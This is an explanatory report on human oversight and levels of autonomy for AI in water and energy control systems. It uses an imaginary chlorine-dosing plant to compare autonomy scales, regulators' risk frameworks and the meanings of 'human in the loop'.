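# Human oversight and levels of autonomy for AI in water, energy and other industrial control systems

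## How water and energy systems are controlled today

Industrial control systems are the sensors, computers and motor-driven devices that run water works, power stations, electricity grids and factories. They start pumps, open valves and disconnect generators at all hours without human approval, because an engineer has specified in advance how they respond to each reading. Plant owners have begun to add models that learn from data, mostly to advise staff but in some cases to change equipment settings directly. Human oversight here means the arrangements by which people approve, watch, stop or reverse a model's actions. Engineers use autonomy levels to describe how work is divided between people and machines, on a scale from manual operation to operation without human involvement.

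The equipment that controls water and energy systems is called operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. Because OT directly affects the physical world, a wrong output can injure people or damage the environment as well as lose data. OT owners therefore typically put safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality. Availability matters because taking a faulty controller offline, as an office might do with a server, could interrupt a town's water supply.

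### From the sensor to the operator

A sensor measures a quantity such as the level in a tank or the chlorine in the water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer in a cabinet beside the equipment, reads the sensor and drives the pumps and valves according to its program. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers the readings from all the controllers, displays them on screens and sends commands back to the controllers. The operator uses a fixed screen or, increasingly, a tablet.

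Most of the work in this chain needs no operator. *Investing in Intelligent Technology* (2024), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guide for wastewater utilities, cites chemical dosing and aeration timing as jobs that programmable controllers already do without active operator input. Its best example is in Cincinnati, where a sewer outfall used to spill about 916 million gallons of untreated wastewater a year when it rained. The sewer district installed gates and weirs that move automatically in response to flow and level sensors, storing storm water until the treatment plant has room for it. The district estimates that the spills fell by 61%. EPA presents AI as a layer on top of such controls that could analyse past data and make predictions.

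Engineers usually draw these control systems as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI fits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight partner agencies from seven countries.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical AI use, according to CISA |
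|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Supplies the data for training models and for spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models in some newer controllers, for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
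| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings), production management systems | Predicts maintenance needs and recommends actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and agents for workflows; analysis of plant data alongside office data |

At Levels 2 and 3, a model has the plant's readings and is close to its controls. Every use CISA lists at these levels produces an alert, a forecast or a recommendation, and a person still takes any action.

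### One chlorine loop, followed round

The rest of this report uses an imaginary water treatment plant, called the example plant. It takes water from a river, filters it, doses it with chlorine and sends it through a contact tank, which gives the chlorine time to kill microbes. The tank's effective contact time is 40 minutes, meaning that 90% of the water stays at least that long. The normal chlorine residual, the concentration left after the chlorine has reacted with substances in the water, is 1.0 mg/L at the tank's outlet. Engineers judge disinfection by multiplying the residual by the effective contact time, which here gives 40 mg·min/L. If the residual fell to 0.8 mg/L, the result would be only 32 mg·min/L.

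The figure of 1.0 mg/L is the setpoint, the target value that the controller tries to hold. A feedback loop does the holding: measure, compare with the setpoint, correct, measure again. In the version that Yokogawa's *Chemical Injection / Dosing Using US1000*, an instrument maker's application note, describes, an analyser sends the residual to a PID controller, which drives the chemical feed pump. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, and the controller's output is

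K × (e + (1/Ti) × ∫e dt + Td × de/dt)

where e is the error, the setpoint minus the reading. The first term responds to the error now, the integral to the error that has piled up, the derivative to how fast the error is changing. K, Ti and Td are settings that an engineer tunes once and then mostly leaves alone.

Suppose it rains upstream. The river carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, and the outlet reading falls from 1.0 to 0.9 mg/L. The controller speeds up the dosing pump, but the outlet reading doesn't respond at first because the water that received the bigger dose takes about 40 minutes to get there. During this dead time the error persists, so the integral term keeps growing and the pump runs even faster. When the stronger water arrives, the reading overshoots 1.0, the controller cuts the dose, and the same delay causes an undershoot. Yokogawa identifies this behaviour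 as the difficulty with an analyser far downstream.

One remedy is to make the controller respond more slowly. In an article on chlorinating treated wastewater, the International Society of Automation suggests starting with a gain (K) that decreases as the dead time grows and an integral time (Ti) of 2.5 times the dead time. For the example plant, Ti is 100 minutes, so the controller adjusts the pump slowly. The article adds that dosing based on the chlorine residual alone will run out of phase with the incoming flow. Plants therefore tend to set the basic dose in proportion to flow, which they can measure immediately, and use the residual to make small corrections.

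Two further devices guard the loop. An alarm tells the operator that a reading has crossed a limit, and changes nothing by itself. An interlock is a rule that forces or blocks an action when some condition holds: in the example plant, it closes the outlet valve if the residual falls below a hard minimum, whatever the setpoint happens to be. (An interlock whose purpose is to prevent a specific hazard counts as a safety function and has to meet stricter requirements.)

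The law may also require the outlet analyser. The Government of Ontario's *Residual chlorine analyzers technical bulletin* (2012) states that a municipal system that relies on chlorine for primary disinfection must measure the residual continuously at or near the point where the contact time ends, using equipment that meets rules on sampling frequency and alarms. The ministry calls these instruments "regulatory" analysers, and calls those that only help to run the plant "process" analysers. Changing the example plant's setpoint therefore also changes a reading that an inspector may check.

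These controls all respond to the analyser's reading, which can differ from what is in the water. According to a City of Santa Barbara operating procedure for a loop that removes chlorine before discharge, a sudden rise in the residual reading may reflect lost sample flow, lost reagent or an analyser out of calibration. In the example plant, a false high reading would make the controller cut the dose to water that needed it, and an interlock wired to the same analyser would not trip.

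The model proposes a new residual setpoint every 15 minutes to save chemical. If its first proposal comes at minute 0, it makes two more, at minutes 15 and 30, before the effect of the first reaches the outlet. The latest reading therefore can't show whether the latest proposal was sound, and the model has to forecast water quality most of an hour ahead.

### Automation, autonomy and the kinds of model

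The chlorine loop adjusts its pump without anyone's approval, but it would count as automation rather than autonomy under the definitions used by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) calls a system automation if it acts on a specific task according to pre-defined rules. Its example is a reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes a set limit, so automation can include critical safety functions. The paper defines autonomy as a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service.

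By this test the PID loop and the interlock are automation. The example plant's model is harder to classify. After training it may be a fixed function, as repeatable as the PID formula, and the regulators note that a model can stay static or keep changing with new data. But no engineer specified what it should propose after a wildfire in the catchment, and it will still propose something, based on patterns in old data. Whether anyone checks that response before it reaches the pump is a separate question. The regulators similarly note that autonomy is possible without AI and that much AI only supports human decisions.

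What a model puts out is the most useful way to tell the kinds apart.

A predictive model outputs an estimate, such as the residual at the outlet 40 minutes from now or the chance that a pump will fail this month. An optimiser outputs the settings that minimise a cost within set constraints. For example, it might pick the cheapest setpoint that keeps the forecast residual above a minimum. The example plant's model is a predictor with an optimiser on top. A reinforcement-learning controller outputs an action for the plant's current state. It is trained by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose the actions that earn the highest numerical reward. In closed-loop AI control, the PLC takes a setpoint or an action from any of these systems without a person approving each change.

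Language models output text. CISA notes that their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. This is acceptable when drafting a report but a problem when controlling a dosing pump. An AI agent acts through software tools. It can query the historian, open a work order or, if given access, send a command to equipment. IWA (2025), a paper from the International Water Association's digital programme, assigns reporting, analysis and the capture of staff knowledge to generative AI, and predicts that agentic AI will make decisions on its own and test scenarios continuously. That is a hope for the sector, and the surveys describe much more modest use.

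### How many utilities use AI

The number of utilities that use AI depends on how AI is defined. CISA classifies ladder logic, a common programming notation for PLCs, as AI that does not use machine learning. Under that definition, almost every utility with a PLC uses AI. The surveys are mostly meant to cover learned models, but they let respondents decide what counts as AI.

*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, published in 2023, is the most careful count of AI use by water utilities, but it is dated because its survey predates ChatGPT. The researchers invited 366 of the 493 US systems on a list of those serving at least 100,000 people each, and got 49 valid answers. Twelve utilities (24%) had used some form of AI, and none had a fully integrated, ongoing application. Only four of the twelve reported using it in treatment; uses involving leaks and pipes were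 more common. Of the 37 that had not used AI or weren't sure, 25 planned to or might within five years. With 49 answers, the margin of error on the 24% is roughly 13 percentage points either way, and the 13% response rate may add bias. SCADA was far more common, used by 93% of North American utilities according to a 2020 figure cited in the paper.

Later surveys have larger samples but ask less specific questions. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) surveys the industry about its concerns every year, and its *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents expect some benefit from generative AI, while 49% have no policy governing its use. Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA’s State of the Water Industry report* states that 2,171 people responded between 21 September and 31 October 2025. These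 figures describe attitudes to generative AI, the kind of AI least likely to be used to control pumps.

WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), published in August, gives the newest figure for actual AI use, with only 2% of utilities using it at scale. The survey covered 100 professionals and was about asset maintenance, so the figure may rest on two answers and is weak evidence. It is consistent, though, with a 2026 survey by the engineering consultancy Black & Veatch, in which more than 600 people in the US water industry rated their expertise in data science and AI at 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 5. Seventy per cent said they collect enough data, but only 19% said they use it effectively.

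Less data is available from outside the United States. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a survey of 64 utilities in 28 countries in which the median score for digital technology was 2.20 out of 3 in distribution networks and 1.83 in wastewater operations, but the score covers digital tools in general, not AI specifically. Gadget's *Water management needs AI* repeats an estimate by Xylem that around 15% of large utilities worldwide use AI, with a forecast of 30% by 2026. Xylem sells digital systems to utilities, and no independent survey cited here supports the forecast.

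None of the 2025 and 2026 figures is a count of plants where a model changes a setpoint by itself. Pilots in which AI advises operators are still getting under way. *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* (Wastewater Digest, March 2026) describes a 31-month Water Research Foundation project that will test AI guidance for operators at two plants.

### Why utilities want more automation, and why many hold back

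The financial case for AI is clearest in disinfection. Laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days, so operators add extra chlorine in case the dose is too low. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes several US plants that gave operators a model's recommended doses, which they could accept or decline. A plant in Pima County, Arizona, cut its disinfectant feed by 49% with no permit violations, and its operators followed the recommendations almost every time. Wilmington, Delaware, is on course to save about $250,000 a year, or 20%. In Pima County, recommendations for aeration blowers, typically a wastewater plant's largest user of electricity, cut the blowers' power use by 10 to 20% within the first month.

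Two employees of the engineering firm Jacobs wrote the article, one of them a regional lead for digital services, and the savings it reports are before-and-after figures. At Woonsocket, Rhode Island, the dose of ferric chloride fell by 15% although operators initially followed only about 40% of the recommendations. The recommendations they followed may have been the large ones, or the attention that came with the project may have led operators to dose less generously anyway, in which case they deserve some of the credit. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do make it plausible that many plants overdose by a wide margin.

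Staffing is the other pressure toward automation. EPA lists the difficulty of recruiting, training and keeping skilled workers among the wastewater sector's main problems, and over half of the respondents to the AWWA survey said that on-call needs and emergency repairs generally require overtime. A controller that works through the night is attractive to a short-staffed utility, as is a model trained on decades of dosing decisions by people who are about to retire. But the shortage also slows adoption. Among utilities that had not met most of their digital objectives, 71% told Black & Veatch that staffing was a barrier to adopting digital tools.

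The first reason for caution is that some of the chlorine the model saves was a safety margin. If the example plant's model lowers the residual from 1.0 to 0.8 mg/L, the plant buys less chemical but loses a fifth of its disinfection value. That may have no downside on an ordinary day, but on a day unlike any in the training data, the plant has a smaller margin just when the model's forecast is least reliable. The engineer Walski, cited in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, objects that such models assume the past predicts the future, though many situations that arise in a water system will not have appeared in the data. CISA lists a slower version of this problem, model drift, in which a model loses accuracy as the process moves away from the data it was built on. CISA adds that a model whose reasoning nobody can follow is hard to diagnose when it goes wrong.

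An AI system that only advises people can also cause harm indirectly, because their decisions can affect safety systems. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper describes a hypothetical AI system that studies maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbines and identifies work the operator could skip. Less maintenance could cause more spurious turbine trips, each followed by a reactor trip, which would place more demands on the protection system.

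Security concerns add to the reluctance. In August 2026, after a series of cyberattacks on water systems in several US states, the water association called for nationwide minimum security requirements (AWWA, 2026). Its statement doesn't connect the attacks with AI, but a model that reads from and writes to the plant network is one more system to defend. Six specialists from the sector, writing in Water Online on 30 September 2026, find some truth in both the enthusiasm for generative AI and the warnings about connecting it to critical infrastructure (*AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*). Their guide to using it safely had not yet been published.

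In the survey that predates ChatGPT, several operators said that critical decisions were best left to humans. One feared that AI would keep people from learning the job, so that they could not do it in an emergency if the system went down. CISA now includes that loss of skill in its table of risks.

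## What autonomy levels measure

Researchers, equipment makers, plant owners and regulators have all drawn up scales of autonomy levels, and one machine can be at level 1 on one scale and level 5 on another. Three versions of the example plant's chlorine system, all using the same trained model, help show why. In the advisory version, the model displays a new residual setpoint every 15 minutes, and the operator types it into the SCADA screen or ignores it. In the approval version, the software sends the setpoint to the PLC after the operator presses a button to accept it. In the autonomous version, the model sends each setpoint to the PLC itself, within operating limits an engineer has fixed, and the screen shows the operator what changed.

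### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people could steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It has ten levels, which later summaries word roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
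4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

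The chlorine model is at level 4 in the advisory version, level 5 in the approval version and level 7 in the autonomous version. The scale measures different things across its range. From 1 to 4 the computer does more of the choosing, from 4 to 7 the person gradually loses the chance to stop it, and from 7 to 10 the main difference is how much the person finds out afterwards. A bad setpoint has the same effect on the water at levels 7 and 10, but someone may notice it sooner at level 7.

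A single decision also involves several tasks. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides them into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system gets four ratings. In all three versions of the chlorine model, the first two stages are highly automated because instruments collect the readings and the model makes the forecast. The versions differ only in who chooses the setpoint and who enters it. The levels don't include the consequences of a wrong action, which the designer weighs separately, along with the automation's reliability and its effects on the operator's workload, attention and skill.

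### Scales for whole plants

The process industries, which include chemicals, oil and gas, usually rate the autonomy of a plant or process unit rather than of a single decision. NAMUR, an association of companies that use process automation, published recommendation NE 161 in 2016. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, says that NE 161 suggested three autonomy levels. The recommendation mainly covers remote operation, and NAMUR's *NE 161 has been revised* (2019) cites unmanned offshore platforms and wastewater plants that run without a night shift.

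However, staffing is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Process Worldwide's *Overcoming Limits in Process Automation*, a report from NAMUR's 2016 assembly, describes a Shell gas field at Groningen in the Netherlands where two people operated 29 production clusters. The clusters were normally unmanned and their routine jobs ran automatically, but the two operators could still have made every non-routine decision remotely.

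ARC Advisory Group, an industrial market research firm, published a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5 in 2020. Level 0 has no automation. At level 1 the control equipment mainly gives people information for their decisions. Level 2 adds feedback loops that hold a setpoint. At level 3 the controls also recognise most abnormal conditions. For example, a batch controller stops making a batch that is out of specification. People must still be available for abnormalities that the programmers didn't foresee. At level 4 the system handles certain situations alone. It might detect that a pump is about to fail, switch to the standby and tell the staff, who then repair the first pump. At level 5 people may not need to intervene at all, as with driverless haul trucks in a mine.

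NAMUR and WIB, a similar Dutch users' association, found these descriptions too general to build from and rewrote the top three levels. Litjens and colleagues define level 3 as semi-autonomous operation of selected units, with people intervening when conditions leave a defined range. At level 4 selected units run by themselves from one planned shutdown to the next, and at level 5 all units do. In their example, a chemical plant starts at level 2, with operators watching and correcting the process. It reaches level 3 by adding controls that predict deviations, and level 4 when the controls can detect start-up, normal running and shutdown and respond to each. At level 5 the plant can also switch to backup sensors when an important instrument fails, and keep running until the next planned shutdown.

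This scale largely measures how long a unit can go without people. *WIB Autonomous Operations* (Litjens, 2024), a set of slides for the same project, aims level 3 at routine jobs that come up daily to weekly and level 4 at those that come up weekly to monthly. The two associations also rate equipment, process and production management separately, because a plant can have excellent process control and still need someone to walk round looking for leaking seals.

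Yokogawa also uses levels 0 to 5 but separates level 2 from level 3 by the kind of technology. A level 2 plant is automated, while a level 3 plant has some components that can learn, adapt and optimise themselves in situations they weren't programmed for, with people coordinating them. At level 4, most subsystems work together without people under specified conditions, and operators must take over when those conditions fail. Yokogawa adds a stage above level 5, "symbiotic autonomy", in which several plants exchange data and resources. Level 5 already operates without people, so the extra stage measures the number of plants involved.

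In the water sector, the engineering consultancy AECOM has a six-step *Wastewater SCADA maturity curve* that runs from "basic" to "pioneering". Staff dose chemicals by hand at step 1, and feedback loops do it at step 3. Step 5 adds predictive control based on several data sources, and step 6 adds AI that controls the whole system and makes decisions autonomously. The curve has a commercial purpose. Schell and Karl, who work on digital water projects at AECOM, use it in *Why SCADA modernization is a priority for water utilities* to persuade utilities to replace ageing systems, and their article ends by inviting readers to contact the firm's team. They put the industry average between steps 2 and 3 but cite no survey. Such an average is doubtful anyway, because it assumes that all the steps are the same size.

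### The NRC's levels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed a scale because it expected nuclear companies to apply for permission to use AI. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 sets out five levels, which it calls "notional":

- **Level 0:** the plant doesn't use AI.
- **Level 1, insight:** AI helps with optimisation, guidance or business processes in ways that would not affect plant safety, security or control.
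- **Level 2, collaboration:** AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, and a person vets them and carries them out.
- **Level 3, operation:** AI makes such decisions and acts on them while people oversee it.
- **Level 4, fully autonomous:** AI operates and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight.

A person makes the decision at both level 1 and level 2, but the two levels differ in whether a mistake could affect the plant's safety, security or control. From level 2 upwards, the levels differ in how much people do. Because the scale switches from measuring the consequences of a mistake to measuring human involvement, an AI system that runs the office heating by itself, with no effect on the reactor, has no obvious level.

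### The chlorine model on every scale

The table applies each scale to the three versions of the chlorine model. Some placements are judgement calls because most of the scales have no separate step for approval. The NRC does not regulate waterworks, so its row is an analogy that treats disinfection as a safety matter. The NAMUR row uses the levels NAMUR developed with WIB, because NAMUR's *WG-PRAXIS „Remote or autonomous operation projects“ published* (2022) describes NE 161 as mostly about applications, limitations and benefits, and refers to the WIB document for target states.

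| Scale | Advises | Acts after approval | Acts alone within limits | What mainly sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Who chooses, who can stop the action, who is told |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, four stages | Person chooses and enters the setpoint | Person chooses, software enters it | Model chooses and enters it | Who does each stage |
| ARC Advisory Group, 0–5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | What the controls can handle |
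| WIB and NAMUR, 0–5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | How long a unit runs without people |
| Yokogawa, 0–5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Whether components learn and adapt |
| NRC, 0–4 | 2 | 2 | 3, or 4 if no one oversees it | Consequence, then human involvement |
| AECOM, 1–6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Which technology the utility has installed |

Only the two research scales distinguish between advice to an operator and a request for approval. The difference matters on a busy shift, because typing in a new setpoint takes more thought than pressing a button to approve one. All three versions have the same position on AECOM's curve, because a utility gets credit for predictive control whether or not anyone checks the predictions.

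The scales disagree even more about the plain PID loop that held the residual at 1.0 mg/L before anyone installed a model. The NRC's scale puts it at level 0 because it contains no AI. *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, Wiese's article for the equipment maker ABB, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars and puts feedback loops at level 1. ARC puts them at level 2, and AECOM puts automatic chemical dosing at step 3. ARC's scale also ranks the loop above the advisory model that guides it. A utility that asks suppliers for a "level 3" chlorine controller would therefore have to specify which scale it is using.

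### Adding the significance of failure

The paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) puts human involvement and consequence on separate axes. The horizontal axis is the amount of AI autonomy. Its left half covers AI that informs or assists a person's decision, and its right half covers AI that makes the decision, with or without a supervisor. The vertical axis is how much a failure would matter for safety or security. The axes form four regions, shown here with examples from the imaginary waterworks.

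| Region | Autonomy | Significance of failure | What follows, according to the regulators | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Low | Low | There may be more flexibility in deployment | A model suggests when to reorder office supplies |
| Two | High | Low | People may have less time to respond to faults, and the model needs upkeep so that it doesn't degrade | A model runs the office heating |
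| Three | Low | High | People can check the output before using it, but the check must be robust because a hidden error could seriously affect safety | A model recommends how often to recalibrate the chlorine analyser |
| Four | High | High | People may not be able to check in time, so the AI must work properly or something more robust must contain its failure | A model sets the chlorine residual with no effective limits |

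The same autonomy level can be harmless in one job and unacceptable in another. The office heating model and the chlorine model both act alone and report afterwards, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the heating model fails, staff can put on warmer clothes. If the chlorine model sets the residual to 0.5 mg/L, the disinfection value falls from 40 to 20 mg·min/L, and people may drink the water before a laboratory has finished testing it.

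Engineers can also move a system down the vertical axis without changing how autonomous it is. Suppose the PLC rejects any setpoint outside 0.9 to 1.2 mg/L. The lowest setpoint the model can then choose gives 36 mg·min/L once the loop has settled, a tenth below normal. The model still acts alone, and may be just as wrong as before, but each mistake now does less. (The limits don't help if the analyser reads high, because the loop would then hold the wrong residual at a perfectly acceptable setpoint.)

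The regulators offer the model as one way of thinking about risk, and they state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. They do not say how to put numbers on either axis, so two competent reviewers could place the same system in different regions, especially when its effects on safety are indirect.

### Does a higher level need stricter review?

The NRC reasons that higher levels mean less reliance on human intervention or oversight and therefore "may require greater regulatory scrutiny". Stated in full, and without the "may", the argument needs five premises:

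1. At a higher level, people check fewer of the system's outputs before they take effect.
2. People's checks catch errors.
3. No other safeguard would catch the errors that people no longer check for.
4. The systems under comparison are wrong equally often, and an uncaught error does equal harm in each.
5. Regulators should review most strictly the systems with the greatest expected harm.

It would follow that a system at a higher level needs stricter review.

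Between levels 4 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, people check less at higher levels almost by definition. This isn't true by definition on AECOM's curve, because a utility can move up several steps while its operators still approve every change. Whether checks catch errors is an empirical question. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people who trust a system completely may stop meaningfully checking it. Whether another safeguard exists depends on the plant, and an interlock with an independent sensor would weaken the argument considerably.

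The assumption of equal error rates and equal harm is the weakest part. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, c the chance that a person catches the error, and h the harm from an uncaught error after the plant's other safeguards have done their work. The expected harm per output is

p × (1 − c) × h

and the autonomy level mainly affects c. Take an advisory system whose users catch 90% of its errors, where each uncaught error does 100 units of harm. Its expected harm is 10p. An autonomous system with no human check, where each error does 5 units of harm, has an expected harm of 5p. If the two are wrong equally often, the advisory system is twice as dangerous although its level is lower. The numbers are invented, but nothing about plants rules them out.

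A relief valve is a good test of the argument because it is fully automatic. Suppose a spring-loaded valve on the example plant's dosing line opens whenever the pressure passes a set value. It opens without anyone's approval and without notifying anyone, which would put it at level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Engineers do review such valves strictly, which fits the argument, but they do so because a burst line could spray staff with chlorine solution. That reason would still apply if a person opened the valve by hand. Requiring an operator's approval would bring the valve down to level 5 and make the plant more dangerous, because the line could burst before the operator responded.

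The NRC avoids this result by excluding the valve from the upper levels of its scale. It defines an autonomous system as one in which training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. A relief valve follows one fixed rule, as does the NRC's example of automation, the reactor protection system. Engineers can test that rule directly and estimate how often the valve will stick. The argument is therefore more plausible for learned systems, whose error rate p is usually much harder to establish, than for automatic devices in general.

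Suppose a model towards the other end of the scale only recommends maintenance intervals. It studies the chlorine analyser's service records and recommends recalibrating it every three months instead of every month. A manager approves the change, so the model is at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the analyser drifts upwards by 0.05 mg/L a month while the PID loop keeps the reading at 1.0 mg/L, the true residual falls to 0.95 mg/L after one month and 0.85 mg/L after three. The disinfection value just before recalibration is then 34 mg·min/L, compared with 38 under the old schedule. An interlock wired to the same analyser would not respond. The manager could have refused the recommendation, but there was no bad reading to see when making the decision.

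This model should get a stricter review than its low level suggests, but even the NRC's scale might not show that. A reviewer who treats calibration as paperwork would put the model at level 1, while one who traces its effect on the chlorine dose would put it at level 2. The two-axis model has the same difficulty. Separating the axes makes reviewers ask about consequences, but they still have to identify them, and the three regulators warn that ordinary engineering practice may miss a secondary effect. Their example, from a discussion of failures with little or no impact on safety, is AI that reduces turbine maintenance.

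The argument holds when comparing versions of the same function. The autonomous chlorine model needs a stricter review than the advisory one because the human check is gone while the model, the water and the interlock are the same. But the argument gives no basis for ranking the chlorine model against the maintenance model. NRC staff seem to have seen this limitation early. In *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration*, Dennis (2023) presented the levels to a public workshop as a starting point and listed autonomy as one of eight characteristics that may affect a review. The others were safety significance, security, explainability, how often the model changes, whether the activity is regulated, what kind of approval it needs and how much experience exists with that use of AI. Dennis was also a main author on the three regulators' paper a year later.

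### The dispute over level scales

Some researchers, including Jamieson and Skraaning, would abandon levels altogether. Their paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, draws on twenty years of simulator studies of complex process control. They wrote it in reply to David Kaber, a human factors researcher who admitted that the evidence for levels was inconsistent but wanted to keep and refine them.

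Jamieson and Skraaning argue, in part, that a plant's automation doesn't form a single hierarchy. They cite a 2013 report by a US aviation working group on airlines that had written rigid automation levels into their policies for pilots. Pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids independently and in different combinations. Several airlines concluded that the simple hierarchy they had assumed didn't exist, so they dropped the rigid levels and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning report the same difficulty in process plants, where protections, controllers and scripts overlap. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and no one said yes. The workshop response is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is stronger because they had used the levels in daily operation.

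A single number also leaves out the conditions in which it applies. The example plant's model might act alone in dry weather and hand control to the operator when a storm muddies the river. Level 3 would then describe only its dry-weather operation, although the utility may most need to know who is in charge during a storm. WIB and NAMUR tie their level 3 to defined operating conditions, but a reader who sees only the number won't know those conditions.

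The more technical objection concerns whether designers can use a machine's level to predict how well people will work with it, as researchers had hoped. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested a range of levels in a simulated control task, partly because intermediate levels might keep operators involved and aware of what was happening. Onnasch and colleagues later combined 18 studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the degree of automation did have predictable effects. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of those studies used participants who weren't students. For those four and their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, they examined the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the level of automation and routine performance of the main task. Performance fell as automation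 rose in one study (−0.82), improved in another (1), and had no relationship with automation in the other three (0).

There are only five studies, and a zero can mean that an experiment was too small to detect a trend. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the ranking method, which they took from the meta-analysis. They accept that levels may predict performance in simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours. Still, the results give a designer little reason to expect that moving the chlorine model from level 7 to level 5 will improve an experienced operator's work, let alone by a known amount.

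According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber argues that levels are handy, that designers have nothing better, and that finer-grained models could predict more accurately. He also pointed out that SAE, the engineering standards body, had adopted levels for self-driving cars. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a tool that predicts poorly isn't handy in safety-critical design, and that the lack of a replacement doesn't make it sound. They doubt that more detail would fix a faulty concept. They also note that SAE left automatic emergency braking out of its levels, even though it takes control of the car's motion. The NRC's treatment of the reactor protection system is similar, in that a device that acts alone to prevent an accident is again hard to place on the scale.

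SAE's example has still influenced industry. Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues (2020) modelled the six-level scale for process plants in *The autonomous industrial plant* on SAE's. Industrial defenders of such scales mostly make a smaller claim than Kaber's. ABB argues that levels help a company see where it is, where it wants to be and what stands in the way, and that the right target depends on risk, benefits, liability and the maturity of the technology. Litjens wants plant owners to use the WIB and NAMUR matrix to discuss with suppliers what the suppliers' products must do. Neither use requires a level to predict how an operator will perform, so the simulator results aren't evidence against either.

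This defence is reasonable as long as the number stays attached to a description. *From control loop to learning system*, a trend report by the trade fair organiser ACHEMA, goes further and claims that maturity models make autonomy measurable. The models rank plants but provide no unit. Going from level 2 to level 3 may take a software update, and going from 3 to 4 may take a new set of pumps. A useful entry for the chlorine model would name the scale, the function (setting the residual), the limits (0.9 to 1.2 mg/L), the weather in which the model may act, and what happens to the water if it is wrong. The level adds very little to an entry with those details.

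In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) instead match the form of human oversight to the function, considering how serious an error would be and how quickly someone must act. Automatic systems could balance loads on a power grid within milliseconds without waiting for a person, provided that other safeguards ensure safety. People would supervise steady operation and could take over. When service is being restored after a failure, a person would have to approve each high-consequence step. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. Sharma and Pursiainen base the scheme on standards, law and earlier research and haven't tested it on a plant. Under the scheme, one plant may use several of these arrangements at the same time and switch between them as conditions change, which a single autonomy level can't express.

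## Approval, supervision and the time to intervene

Utilities and suppliers often describe oversight as human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop instead of using levels of autonomy. These phrases are imprecise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields that used it differently. The person's role is to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in autonomous weapons, and to give feedback that can improve the model in machine learning. A supplier who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these.

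### What happens if the person does nothing?

The arrangements differ in what happens when the model produces a new dose setpoint and the person responsible does nothing. If the dose stays the same, that person is in the loop. If the dose changes, but the person could have stopped or reversed the change before it did harm, they are on the loop. If the dose changes and nobody could have intervened in time, people are out of the loop.

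The test adapts the distinction between a gate and a switch in Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). A person in the loop is a gate because no output takes effect without them, while a person on the loop is a switch because the process runs by default and they can divert it. Sheridan and Verplank's scale moves from gate to switch between level 5, where the operator must approve a change, and level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto it. If the operator is absent, the change does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

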